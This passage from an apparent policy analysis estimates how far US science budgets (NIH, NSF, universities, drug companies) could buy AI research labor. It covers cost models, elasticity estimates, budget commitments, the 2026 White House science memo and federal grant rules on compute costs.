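
The net gain in research labor also depends on where the money comes from. If the NIH took its $4.75 billion from pay, it would lose about 47,500 people at $100,000 each. At c = $10,000, it would gain ten researcher-equivalents for each person lost. At c = $100,000, it would gain one, leaving the total unchanged, and at c = $1 million, it would lose ten people for each researcher-equivalent gained. AI labor can multiply a workforce on a fixed budget only if c is far below the cost of a person. If the two are about equal, a funder would buy AI labor for other reasons, such as speed or abilities it can't hire.

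### Budgets for tenfold and hundredfold gains

The calculation also works in reverse, starting from a target gain. A funder that keeps all its human researchers needs nine researcher-equivalents per human researcher for a tenfold gain, and 99 for a hundredfold gain. The percentages and multiples in brackets show the cost relative to the funder's whole current budget.

| Gain | c = $10,000 | c = $100,000 | c = $1 million |
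|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, tenfold | $16 billion (34%) | $162 billion (3.4 times) | $1.6 trillion (34 times) |
| NIH, hundredfold | $178 billion (3.8 times) | $1.8 trillion (38 times) | $18 trillion (375 times) |
| All US R&D, tenfold | $153 billion (15%) | $1.5 trillion (1.5 times) | $15 trillion (15 times) |
| All US R&D, hundredfold | $1.7 trillion (1.7 times) | $17 trillion (17 times) | $168 trillion (170 times) |

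Only the tenfold gains at $10,000 fit within existing budgets. To get one, the NIH would have to spend a third of its money on compute. That is about as much as it can plausibly be spending on thinking now, and far more than it could find without cutting something else. The country as a whole would need to spend 15%. Every hundredfold gain costs more than the whole budget, and the last one in the table costs more than the world economy produces in a year.

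National purchases on this scale would also raise the price, c, because sellers could not supply that much extra capacity quickly. A hundredfold gain for all US R&D at $10,000 would cost more than twice what the four largest technology companies are investing this year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The NIH's tenfold gain is small enough that it would hardly change the price.

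A funder could instead hold its spending at a tenth of its budget and wait for c to fall. The NIH would reach a tenfold gain when c fell to about $2,900, and a hundredfold gain at about $270. The table shows how long each would take if c fell five- to tenfold a year.

| Value of c today | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.5–0.8 | 1.6–2.3 |
| $100,000 | 1.5–2.2 | 2.6–3.7 |
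| $1 million | 2.5–3.6 | 3.6–5.1 |

If the trend holds, even the most expensive starting point delays a tenfold gain by only about two to three years compared with the cheapest. Any realistic budget increase would shift the date by less than that. Doubling the NIH's appropriation would bring each date forward by about four or five months at most. But if the work always requires the newest and most expensive model, waiting may not help, and the earlier table of budgets is closer to a lasting limit.

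### The assumption that matters most

These results depend most on c, the amount of compute it takes to do one researcher's work. Raising the compute share from 10% to 30% triples the number of researcher-equivalents. Switching from Astra to Sol multiplies it by five if the cheaper model is good enough, and paying subscription prices instead of metered ones would multiply it by 20. But in the swarm experiment, c changes a hundredfold depending on whether all of the potential papers count or only one in a hundred, and the partial check cannot yet rule out much of that range.

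There is little public evidence on this point. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run. Outsiders often cannot see how many failed attempts preceded a published success, or what those attempts cost. To measure this directly, researchers could give a swarm and a human research group the same field and the same few months, record everything each spent, and have experts judge the results without knowing which group produced them.

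## How much more research does a fixed budget yield when thinking gets cheaper?

Ten times as much research labor rarely produces ten times as much research. A project also needs experiments, materials and people to check the results, and cheap AI barely lowers their price. A drug company with a hundred times as many ideas for drugs still has to test them on patients. The yield of a fixed budget therefore depends on how much of it originally went to thinking, and on how well more thinking can replace the other things the budget buys.

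### A cost function for research

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. If thinking gets 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a funder that wants the most research for its money raises its ratio of thinking to experiments by about σ percent. When σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, whatever they cost. Inputs are called complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

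Let *a* be thinking's original share of the cost of research, and let the price of thinking fall to a fraction p of its old level. "Experiments" here means everything else in the budget, including human checking and overhead, and their price stays the same. If σ is the same at all prices, the cost of a unit of research falls to this fraction of what it was:

[a·p^(1−σ) + (1−a)]^(1/(1−σ))

One divided by this fraction shows how many times as much research the old budget now buys. (At σ = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, but the formula approaches p^a as σ gets close to one, so economists use that instead.)

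Suppose a research program spends half its money on thinking, and thinking becomes a hundred times cheaper, so that *a* is 0.5 and p is 0.01. If σ is 0.5, then p^(1−σ) is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. The bracket is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55. The outer exponent is 1/0.5 = 2, so the unit cost is 0.55² = 0.3025, and the same budget buys 3.3 times as much research. The table shows other values of σ, assuming the funder divides its budget in the most productive way. All amounts except the budget share are multiples of the original level.

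| σ | Research output | Output if thinking were free | Thinking's share of budget | Thinking used | Experiments run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4 | 9% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 10 | 20% | 40 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 50% | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | no limit | 99% | 198 | 0.02 |

At σ = 0.5, output can rise at most fourfold, however cheap thinking gets. If thinking were free, the funder would put its whole budget into experiments and run twice as many, and unlimited thinking would at most double the yield of each experiment.

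In the same row, thinking's share of the budget falls from 50% to 9%, although the funder uses 18 times as much of it. If the funder kept spending half its money on thinking, it would get 100 times as much thinking as before but only twice as much research, because it would run no more experiments than before. So when thinking is a poor substitute for experiments and checking, the funder moves money to them. The budget then limits how many experiments the funder can run and how many results it can check, but it doesn't meaningfully limit AI labor, since the funder could buy more and has no reason to.

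At σ = 2, the funder would drop 98% of its experiments and still get 50 times as much research. That may be possible where calculation can replace measurement, but it's hard to believe a biology laboratory could do it. This is a reason to doubt that σ is near 2 in most of science.

These figures also ignore duplicated work, which would make the gains smaller.

### What this means for actual budgets

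Half is a high share for thinking. The earlier estimates were 15–30% for universities and drug companies and 20–45% for companies in general. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* suggests why the share is low in medicine. It lists 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judges that only six of them need abstract reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. Most of the others involve things like preparing tissue samples or operating microscopes. (A few, such as planning studies, look closer to what AI can do now than when Epoch AI made the list.)

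The fall in price is easier to justify. If a human researcher costs $100,000 a year and a researcher-equivalent costs $10,000, thinking already costs a tenth of its old price. If the price keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, it would reach a hundredth in another 12 to 17 months. If a researcher-equivalent instead costs $100,000 today, thinking hasn't become cheaper yet, and a hundredth is two to three years away. The next table shows how much research a fixed budget would then buy, again as a multiple of what it bought before.

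| Thinking's original share | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (low estimate, universities and drug companies) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 30% (high estimate, universities and drug companies) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 31 |
| 45% (high estimate, all companies) | 2.8 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 46 |
| 95% (a field like mathematics) | 48 | 63 | 79 | 95 |

With σ at 0.7, a university or drug company would get 1.5 to 2.3 times as much research from the same budget if thinking cost a hundredth as much. Even if thinking were free, it would get only 1.7 to 3.3 times as much. These gains are large compared with the few percent by which research budgets rise or fall each year, but far smaller than the tenfold and hundredfold increases in research labor priced in the previous section.

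Mathematics is different because it spends little on anything besides thinking. If 95% of a field's budget goes to thinking, output rises almost 50-fold even when σ is only 0.5.

Only thinking that AI can do belongs in *a*, since any task that still needs a person keeps its old price. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model of AI research, includes a share of tasks that only humans can do, which shrinks as the technology improves. Better AI can therefore stretch a budget both by getting cheaper and by taking on more tasks, and the second soon matters more when σ is below one. In the table's σ = 0.7 column, a laboratory gets 2.3 times its old output if AI takes over tasks worth 30% of the budget instead of 15%, but only 1.7 times if AI stays at 15% and becomes free.

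### The cost of checking

In the agent-swarm experiment, human review of the output would cost far more than the AI usage. Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that checking each of their 53 items (45 potential papers and eight proposed experimental programs) takes three working days, or about 160 days in all, an estimate they think is probably too low. If a reviewer with the right expertise costs $150,000 for a 230-day year, the review would cost about $104,000, seven times the $15,000 that the AI usage would have cost at metered prices. Making the AI free would cut the $119,000 total by only 13%.

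The values of c in the previous section don't include this cost. Computing and checking costs both grow with the number of papers, so if a person checked everything, every metered-price value of c in the swarm table would rise about eightfold. A researcher-equivalent at $10,000 would cost about $79,000, and one at $100,000 would cost about $790,000. A human researcher's pay already covers the time they spend checking their own work. Eightfold is probably too high for the table's lower rows, which assume most papers are worthless, because an expert can often reject a worthless paper in much less than three days.

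Scientists who use AI for everyday work seem to check its output less thoroughly than this. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. This checking reduces the gain, but most of them still save a lot of time overall.

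Some of the checking can also become cheap. Lean already checks formal proofs, and agents can review each other's work. Reviewing agents caught every error that Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in their agents' output, including some major ones, before either researcher had looked at it. But AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors. According to research that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, a panel of nine AI judges can be worth about two independent votes.

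They suggest that experts check a random sample of the work agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. If people checked one item in ten, the swarm's review bill would fall to about $10,000 and the total to about $25,000. Human review would then no longer be the largest cost, at least in fields that accept work no person has read. ScientistTwo, an automated research system, already works somewhat like this. It wrote 86 papers, AI reviewers did most of the assessment, and people read only 33.

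The cost of experiments is harder to reduce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives the example of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent most of a decade finding out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. He then described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent, and within two days it ranked the same unpublished explanation first among five. Having that idea at the start could have saved the team years, but they would still have needed laboratory work to show that it was right.

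Google DeepMind expects this validation step to hold back most fields, because cells take time to grow and chemical reactions to finish. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay by a science philanthropist, argues that public money should therefore shift from ideas to instruments, such as electron microscopes that cost tens of millions of dollars. It points out that astronomers and particle physicists already have more hypotheses than they can test, and reports that China is building more than 90 very large research facilities.

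Under the cost function with σ below one, once thinking is nearly free, halving its price again adds almost nothing to the research a budget can buy, while halving the price of experiments doubles it. This makes automated laboratories, where robots run the experiments, attractive. The NSF has put $100 million into a network of them. Google DeepMind is also investing in such laboratories, but acknowledges that they are expensive to build and suit only some fields.

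### What is known about σ

Nobody has a good estimate of σ between AI labor and experiments, so the evidence has to come from older kinds of research and from other industries.

The most relevant long-run estimate is from Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*. They use US data from 1968 to 2019 to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution, between research staff and research capital, which ranges from computers to telescopes. With patent applications as the measure of output, they find a σ of 0.7–0.8, and two other measures largely support the result. They also dispute Bloom and colleagues' claim that ideas are getting harder to find. In their view, finding ideas now takes more equipment, and equipment has been scarce.

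A US Census Bureau working paper, *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), also finds that labor and capital are probably complements in research. It attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labor.

Applying these estimates to a hundredfold fall in the price of thinking is a big extrapolation. In the data Growiec and colleagues use, research capital grew 3.4% a year and research staff 2.1%, so capital per researcher only about doubled in half a century. AI would push the ratio the other way, toward much more thinking per unit of capital, and much further than it moved in those data. The cost function assumes that σ stays constant over that whole range, and nobody has tested that.

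Economists have better data for manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval 2014) used plant-level data to estimate that σ between capital and labor in US manufacturing was about 0.7. The published version (Oberfield and Raval 2021) gives a range of 0.5–0.7. Epoch AI uses the 0.7 figure to argue that AI systems improving their own software would stall before they became ten times more efficient, because they would lack the computing capacity for experiments. It also observes that decades of automating the programming side of research did not dramatically accelerate science. But manufacturing is a weak guide to AI research, and Epoch AI accepts that σ there could be one or higher.

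*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) is one of two studies that look at AI research directly. It analyzed 151 image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2021. Its estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between scientists and training compute cluster tightly around one. These estimates cover only two tasks in a field with plenty of data, whereas most sciences need experiments to get new data.

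In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies divided their research spending between staff and compute. They estimated σ using the pattern in the first table, where an input's share of spending rises as it gets cheaper if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it, which gives a σ of 2.58.

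The companies' models were also getting bigger, though, so an experiment on a model nearly as large as the biggest became more expensive relative to wages. If researchers need such experiments, the companies were spending a growing share on something whose relative price was rising, as happens with complements. This measure gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the standard error is about 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data, so the true value could be zero or as high as 0.7.

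If thinking cost a hundredth as much, the program that spends half its money on thinking would get about 65 times as much research with a σ of 2.58, and twice as much with a σ of zero. The same data therefore support almost any answer, depending on what counts as an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

A σ of 0.7 is a reasonable working value for laboratory science, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also assumes a σ between zero and one. But the evidence for 0.7 is thin enough that a value of one wouldn't be surprising.

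### Reasons σ could be higher

Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates, and the AI tool Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs showed benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to estimate σ, and the example comes from the company that makes the tool. But if AI reliably chose this well, a funder could substitute thinking for experiments and find the same number of promising drugs with fewer tests.

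Theory-heavy fields have more room to replace experiments with computation. Google DeepMind points out that a computer can do the validation in mathematics and much of computer science. Physicists and engineers can also sometimes replace a measurement with a calculation, if the underlying equations are well understood.

A science agency may also have a higher σ than any laboratory it funds. Oberfield and Raval's figure for manufacturing combines changes within plants with shifts of production between them. An agency can make a similar shift by funding less bench science and more mathematics and theoretical physics, where cheaper thinking yields the most additional research. How much this raises σ depends on what the agency wants from its money. The NSF could probably shift some funding toward theory and still do its job. The NIH has less freedom because theoretical work can't replace cancer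 trials.

### Data that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest how AI companies could measure σ for their own research. The best method would be to give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labor and experimental compute and compare what they achieve. This is expensive, though using AI labor instead of human labor would reduce the cost. An even cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both.

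We would probably learn little from the survey. In the program that spends half its money on thinking, doubling only the thinking would raise output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. With a hundred times as much thinking and the same number of experiments, output would double if σ is 0.5 and rise about 30-fold if σ is 2. A company could test this by running a hundred times as many agents for a few weeks, though it could not hire a hundred times as many people.

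## How fast can funders move money from existing commitments to compute?

A funder can redirect much less in a year than its budget suggests, because it has already committed most of the money. The NIH had $47.5 billion for fiscal 2026, but most of it went to projects approved in earlier years and to the agency's own laboratories and staff. The earlier tables are based on moving a tenth of each budget into compute, but they don't account for how long that would take.

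### The yearly appropriation

Congress funds US science agencies one fiscal year at a time, and each fiscal year starts on October 1. The agencies send their plans to the White House Office of Management and Budget about a year before that. An agency that decides in late 2026 to request more money for compute is therefore planning for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The EU sets its research program seven years at a time. It can adjust the details each year, but its next chance for a large change is 2028.

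Congress usually passes agency budgets late, and agencies generally can't start new programs under the stopgap laws that fund them in the meantime. For fiscal 2025, Congress passed a series of stopgap laws and settled the NSF's budget only in March 2025, at the previous year's level, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The NIH's budget for fiscal 2026 became law four months into that fiscal year. Funding for fiscal 2027 is still unsettled, with a deadline of December 11.

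Money can be slow to arrive even after Congress has approved it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) releases it to agencies and can attach conditions. In fiscal 2026 it asked the NSF for a detailed spending plan within 15 days, according to OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities*, which reproduces the release documents. The NIH had committed only half of its money for outside research by June 30, three-quarters of the way through the year, according to calculations in the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026* (2026). An agency that has to commit the other half in three months has little time to design a new kind of award.

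### Money promised to running awards

Until 2025, the NIH typically approved a project for several years, often four or five, but paid for it one year at a time. Researchers did not have to compete again for each year's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). If total spending is steady and all awards last five years, four-fifths of each year's grant money goes to projects already running, or three-quarters if all awards last four years.

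The NIH has no legal duty to keep these promises, but it has nearly always done so. According to a dissent by Supreme Court Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, it terminated fewer than six grants midstream between 2012 and January 2025. Under the Trump administration, the NIH's parent department had ended 1,392 NIH grants by April 2026, with $539 million left to spend. These cancellations quickly freed only about 1.4% of what the NIH spends outside the agency in a year, although ending a grant also frees the payments planned for later years.

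In 2025 the NIH began paying for more awards in full at the start. ACT for NIH's *The Mounting Toll of Multi-Year Funding on American Biomedical Research* (2026), a leaflet from an advocacy group, gives the example of a four-year grant worth $500,000 a year. Paid up front, it costs the NIH $2 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, so the agency can start fewer projects at first. The NIH made about 22% fewer new competitive grants in fiscal 2025 than the year before, and the success rate for research project applications fell from 19% to 13%, partly because more people applied.

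Later budgets become more flexible, because less of the money is already committed to old projects. The NIH gives this as its reason for the change, and it planned to set aside half of its money for new research projects to fund awards of this kind, according to the AAMC. Congress, worried about success rates, has limited such awards to their fiscal 2025 level. The administration wants to fund all new awards this way in fiscal 2027.

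The NSF has fewer existing commitments, because it already pays for most grants in full at the start. It pays the rest, called continuing grants, in installments. Briefly's *Total NSF, NIH Funding Didn't Plunge in Fiscal 2025*, a summary of an analysis in the journal Science, reports that the NSF cut new continuing grants from 2,600 to 1,100 in fiscal 2025 and paid some existing ones early. The NSF made about 11,000 new research grants in 2024, so roughly a quarter were continuing grants. If these last five years and are of average size, they committed about a fifth of the NSF's grant money before the change. The true share was probably higher, since continuing grants tend to be larger.

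The NSF also spends roughly $1 billion a year running facilities such as telescopes, research ships and Antarctic stations, and it can't easily pause this spending to buy something else. After paying for facilities, administration and existing grants, it has perhaps two-thirds of its budget left to commit each year.

### How much of the NIH's budget comes free

The table shows how much of the NIH's budget would be open to new uses under three policies if the budget stayed at $47.5 billion and the agency kept its own laboratories and staff as they are. Outside awards, which take 83% of the budget, are all assumed to last five years, with a fifth of them ending each year.

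| What the NIH does | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays yearly and replaces each award that ends with another five-year award | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Pays yearly and starts no more ordinary awards | 17% ($7.9 billion) | 50% ($24 billion) | 83% ($39 billion) |
| Pays for every new award in full at the start | 17% | 50% | 83% |

The second row shows the total the NIH could have moved to compute by that year if it turned away every laboratory whose grant ended. In the third row, the NIH keeps funding ordinary projects, but the $7.9 billion available in the first year pays for only a fifth as many.

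A more realistic policy would move a quarter of the money that becomes available into compute. This would raise the compute share, s, to about 4% in the first year, 12% in the third and 21% in the fifth. The NIH could reach the 10% share assumed earlier after about two and a half years. Even this would be painful, because laboratories whose grants have just ended usually want the same money to continue their work.

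### Universities and drug companies

Universities have more freedom with the $21.3 billion they spend on research they choose and finance themselves, but much of that money is also committed. If tenured professors stay for 30 years, only about 3% of their posts open up through retirement each year. A university that promises PhD students five years of support can reconsider about a fifth of its stipends each year.

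Outside fellowships add little flexibility because the money is tied to the student. The NSF's main graduate fellowship pays a $37,000 stipend and $16,000 toward education costs in each of three years, or $159,000 in all. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks federal grants, found that the NSF committed 2.6 times as much per fellowship in 2025 as in 2022–2024, which suggests that the NSF now pays for new fellowships in advance.

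Donors also restrict how universities can spend gifts. About four-fifths of Harvard's endowment is reserved for particular purposes, such as professorships and scholarships. A gift for a classics professorship, for example, can't be spent on compute for chemistry research.

A drug company can change its budget at any time, but clinical trials take years to finish. Trials before and after approval accounted for 62% of research spending in the industry survey described earlier. If a trial lasts three years on average, about a third of this money, or 21% of the research budget, becomes available each year as trials end. Preclinical work, another 15%, is easier to reorganize. In principle, a company could therefore redirect about a third of its research budget in the first year without stopping a trial.

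To fund its next promising drug, a company usually needs the money freed by a trial that has just ended. Stopping a trial early frees money sooner but wastes much of what the company has already spent on it, and the company still has to look after the patients who enrolled.

### Moving money inside a grant

Once a laboratory has a grant, it can often change its spending much faster than the agency can. An investigator with a US federal grant can usually move money between direct cost categories, for example from salaries to supplies, without asking the agency. Investigators need permission to change a project's aims or to cut their own time on it substantially. The NIH treats a shift of 25% or more of the total award in one category as a possible sign that the project has changed. Many smaller NIH grants don't have a detailed budget by category.

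Suppose a postdoc on the $500,000-a-year grant from the earlier example leaves, and the post costs $80,000 a year, including benefits. The investigator could leave the post empty and spend the money on AI research labor, if the cost rules in the next section allow it. This would move 16% of the grant, which is below the 25% mark. The money would buy eight researcher-equivalents if c is $10,000 a year, but less than one if c is $100,000.

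When a postdoc leaves, an investigator who thinks the laboratory needs AI more than another postdoc can spend the salary on AI instead. This requires no agency decision and no layoffs. Other laboratories can make the same choice as posts fall vacant, so spending can shift across a whole field while the agency's official priorities stay the same.

Investigators could move large amounts to compute by leaving posts empty when staff leave. Pay is about 46% of an NIH award. If two-thirds of that goes to students, postdocs and other temporary staff who stay for four years on average, posts worth about 8% of the award become vacant each year. Across the NIH's outside awards, that is $3 billion. If investigators left half of these posts empty, they would move $1.5 billion a year. Under the realistic policy above, the NIH would move about $2 billion in the first year.

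These turnover figures are assumptions, and many laboratories couldn't leave half their vacant posts unfilled, because someone still has to run the experiments and universities want to train students. The shift should be fastest in mathematics and computational fields, where less of a departing postdoc's work is physical.

### The White House report and memo

The White House wants agencies to change what they fund and how they fund it. *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), a July report to the president, argues that US science depends too much on a few established institutions and is not ready for AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and OMB director Russell Vought attached a memo that sets research priorities for the fiscal 2028 budget.

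The memo directs agencies to fund research that uses AI as a new instrument of discovery, along with models for particular sciences, shared datasets and automated laboratories. Agencies should also make support for the Genesis Mission, a federal program on AI for science, a central priority. The instruction most relevant to AI research labor is to expand researchers' access to compute and to buy it from commercial providers where that is cost-effective. Kratsios and Vought do not set a share or amount for compute, and they leave much to each agency's judgment.

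For funding individuals, the memo favors fellowships that researchers can take to another institution. It also calls for more grants of five years or longer, with all the money set aside in the first year, though agencies could take it back if a project goes badly. For exploratory work, it recommends "fast grants" with applications of a few pages and decisions in under a month. Agencies could also give individual reviewers "golden tickets", which let them recommend an unusual proposal that a panel might reject.

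Agencies with at least $3 billion in research funding had 90 days, until October 19, to submit action plans. These plans cover only funding practices, such as long grants and fast grants, which agencies can start changing within their fiscal 2026 and 2027 budgets. The AI priorities go through the normal fiscal 2028 budget process, so the 90-day deadline does little to speed up spending on compute.

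The NSF began to respond before the deadline. In August it announced 12 funding opportunities worth over $1.5 billion, offering up to five years of support. It especially welcomes projects that use AI and automation to make new kinds of science possible, but it has not reserved a share of the money for them. In a letter titled *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, the agency's acting head promises more fast grants and trials of golden tickets (Stone, 2026).

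The NSF's fast grants are small. Monmouth University lists their limits as $300,000 for urgent work and $400,000 for early, risky ideas. But $300,000 would buy 30 researcher-equivalents for a year at c = $10,000, so even a small grant could pay for a serious trial of AI research labor.

Other agencies made announcements at a White House science summit on October 8. The NIH (2026) reported a record number of grants to early-career investigators and a new recruitment program for its own laboratories, while NASA (2026) launched two science and technology initiatives. IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026) values all the summit's initiatives at more than $6 billion. That total includes contributions from companies, universities and philanthropies, so it does not show how much money agencies have moved within their budgets.

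Democrats in Congress object that the administration has disrupted the research system it says it wants to renew. At a July hearing, they criticized the disruption of grants and asked whether Kratsios's office was influencing individual NSF awards, which Kratsios denied (McKenzie 2026, *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*). The complaint about disruption has some support, since by early September the NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years (Zhang 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*).

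At the hearing, a representative also cited an allegation in Nature that the administration was redirecting about $1.5 billion of NSF funding to White House initiatives. That would be about 17% of the NSF's annual budget. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, reports that Kratsios referred questions about this to the NSF. If the allegation is correct, the White House can apparently get an agency to move money quickly, but at the expense of existing research programs.

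The memo also calls for long grants with all the money set aside in the first year, but Congress limits such awards at the NIH. If Congress keeps that limit, the NIH can't follow this part of the memo very far. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump’s new science strategy change US research?* says that many agencies already have similar programs or pilots, but that adopting them across every research agency would be a transformation.

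### Budgets against AI prices

AI prices change much faster than any of these budgets. OpenAI raised and cut prices within three weeks in September 2026, while Kratsios reports that some federal grants take nearly two years from application to award. The table shows how far the price of a fixed level of AI performance would fall in the time several funding decisions take, if that price fell five- to tenfold a year.

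| Decision | Time it takes | Fall in price meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator moves money from a vacant post | Up to a month | Up to about 1.2-fold |
| An agency decides on a fast grant under the memo | Under a month | Under about 1.2-fold |
| A priority in the July 2026 memo reaches the start of fiscal 2028 | 14 months | 7- to 16-fold |
| A slow grant goes from application to award | Two years | 25- to 100-fold |

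A researcher who requests $100,000 for compute in a slow grant application could need only $1,000 to $4,000 for the same work by the time the money arrives. The cost could also rise if the work by then requires a newer, more expensive model. Being able to move money within the grant helps in both cases, because the researcher can spend the savings on experiments or cover a higher bill from elsewhere in the budget. A long compute contract at today's prices would remove much of this advantage.

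Slow budgets may also matter less than they seem to. Under the realistic policy, the NIH's compute share triples between the first and third years, from 4% to 12%. Over the same two years, c would fall 25- to 100-fold for work that doesn't need the newest model. The number of researcher-equivalents the NIH could buy would therefore rise 75- to 300-fold, with only a factor of three coming from the larger compute share.

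The first few percent make a bigger difference. A laboratory that now spends 0.2% of its budget on AI would get 20 times as much AI research labor by raising that share to 4%, even if prices stayed the same. On a $500,000 grant, the increase would be $19,000 a year, less than a quarter of what the postdoc who left had cost.

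## Which compute costs do grant rules allow?

US federal grant rules set no maximum for the share of a grant that can go to AI. When a postdoc leaves, an investigator can generally spend the $80,000 on AI research labor instead, as long as the work serves the project. But some rules make one way of buying compute much more expensive than another, and universities add their own rules.

The federal rules, which cover grants from all the main science agencies, are in part 200 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2 CFR 200), also known as the Uniform Guidance. eCFR's *Cost Principles*, the government's online text as of July 2026, lists dozens of kinds of cost. It includes cloud servers as an allowable cost but doesn't list AI models. Unlisted costs can still be allowed, but a university has to treat them like similar listed costs and apply some general tests.

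### The tests a cost has to pass

A cost has to be necessary for the project and reasonable, meaning no higher than a prudent person would have paid in the same circumstances. This test depends on the situation when the university made the decision, so an AI run that turns out to be useless can still be an allowable cost. Market prices also matter. An auditor could object if a laboratory paid for GPT-6 Astra when Sol would have done the work equally well at a fifth of the price per token, but few auditors could tell whether Sol would have been as good.

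A cost must also be allocable, meaning that a grant pays only for what benefits its own project. When two projects share a purchase, each pays in proportion to its benefit. The University of North Texas' *Cost Allocation* gives the example of a laboratory that buys 12 gallons of a solution, uses three on one award and nine on another, and charges them 25% and 75% of the price. Likewise, if two projects share a $200 AI subscription and one used a quarter of the tokens, according to usage logs, that project pays $50. If the projects' shares can't be separated, the university can split the cost by any reasonable method that it documents, such as researchers' hours. No grant can pay for the part of the subscription used for teaching or private purposes.

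This test is harder to meet when agents choose their own questions. The agent swarm described earlier worked across whole fields, and a grant for one optimization problem could not pay for all of that work. The laboratory would have to keep the agents within the project's aims or find other money for the rest.

Universities must also treat costs consistently. If a university pays for a campus-wide chatbot out of overhead, a laboratory can't charge a grant directly for a second chatbot that it uses for the same everyday purposes. The rules do let a university charge a project directly for unusually heavy use of something that overhead normally covers, such as electricity. Running thousands of agents for a single project looks like a similar case. AI help with writing the next grant application normally belongs in overhead, because overhead covers the cost of preparing proposals.

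Finally, the university must incur the cost during the period the grant covers and keep adequate records. If the agency later rejects a cost, the university must refund it with interest. The university can ask for written approval in advance, but the risk of a refund gives its accountants a reason to be stricter than the federal rules about new types of spending.

### Iowa's rule on subscriptions

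The University of Iowa seems to have done this. Its July 2025 memo to researchers, *Guidance on Token Purchases or Subscriptions for Large Language Models* (Zumbach and McGuire, 2025), classifies both subscriptions and bulk purchases of tokens as prepayments. Researchers may not use money from two of the university's grant funds, 500 and 510, for either. The memo recommends paying as you go for all types of funding, though it notes that subscriptions and bulk purchases may be cheaper.

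For heavy users, subscriptions are far cheaper than metered prices. An Iowa laboratory that ran the same agent swarm on one of these grant funds would have to pay metered prices, nearly 20 times what the subscriptions cost. A researcher who uses $30 worth of tokens a month would save money under the same rule by paying for those tokens instead of a $200 subscription. Iowa allows reasonable prepayments from other funds, so a laboratory could buy subscriptions with gift money.

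Zumbach and McGuire don't cite a federal rule for the ban. It likely exists because tokens bought in bulk near the end of a grant could be used for something else, or after the grant is over. The agency could also end the grant early, which is a real concern after the recent cancellations of NIH grants. The university generally can't charge a terminated grant for leftover items that it could use elsewhere, and unused tokens probably fit that description.

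These are good arguments against buying a year's supply of tokens, but weak ones against a monthly subscription, which leaves at most a few weeks of prepaid use. The federal rules let grants pay for subscriptions to technical journals, which readers normally pay for in advance. The test of reasonableness could even count against Iowa's approach, since a prudent person would rarely pay nearly 20 times as much for the same usage. But under the same test, departing from the university's written policies counts against a cost, so an Iowa investigator is safer paying the higher price.

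### How overhead favors machines

Most universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government, which adds that percentage to part of each grant's direct costs. Rates generally range from 30% to 70%, and the median was about 56% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026).

Under eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2024), the rate applies to pay, supplies, services and travel, but not to equipment, rental costs or tuition. Equipment means an item that lasts more than a year and costs at least $10,000, or at least the university's own threshold if that is lower. The table shows what $100,000 of direct spending costs a grant at a 55% rate, assuming the $10,000 threshold.

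| Purchase | Overhead | Total cost to the grant |
|---|---|---|
| AI at metered prices | $55,000 | $155,000 |
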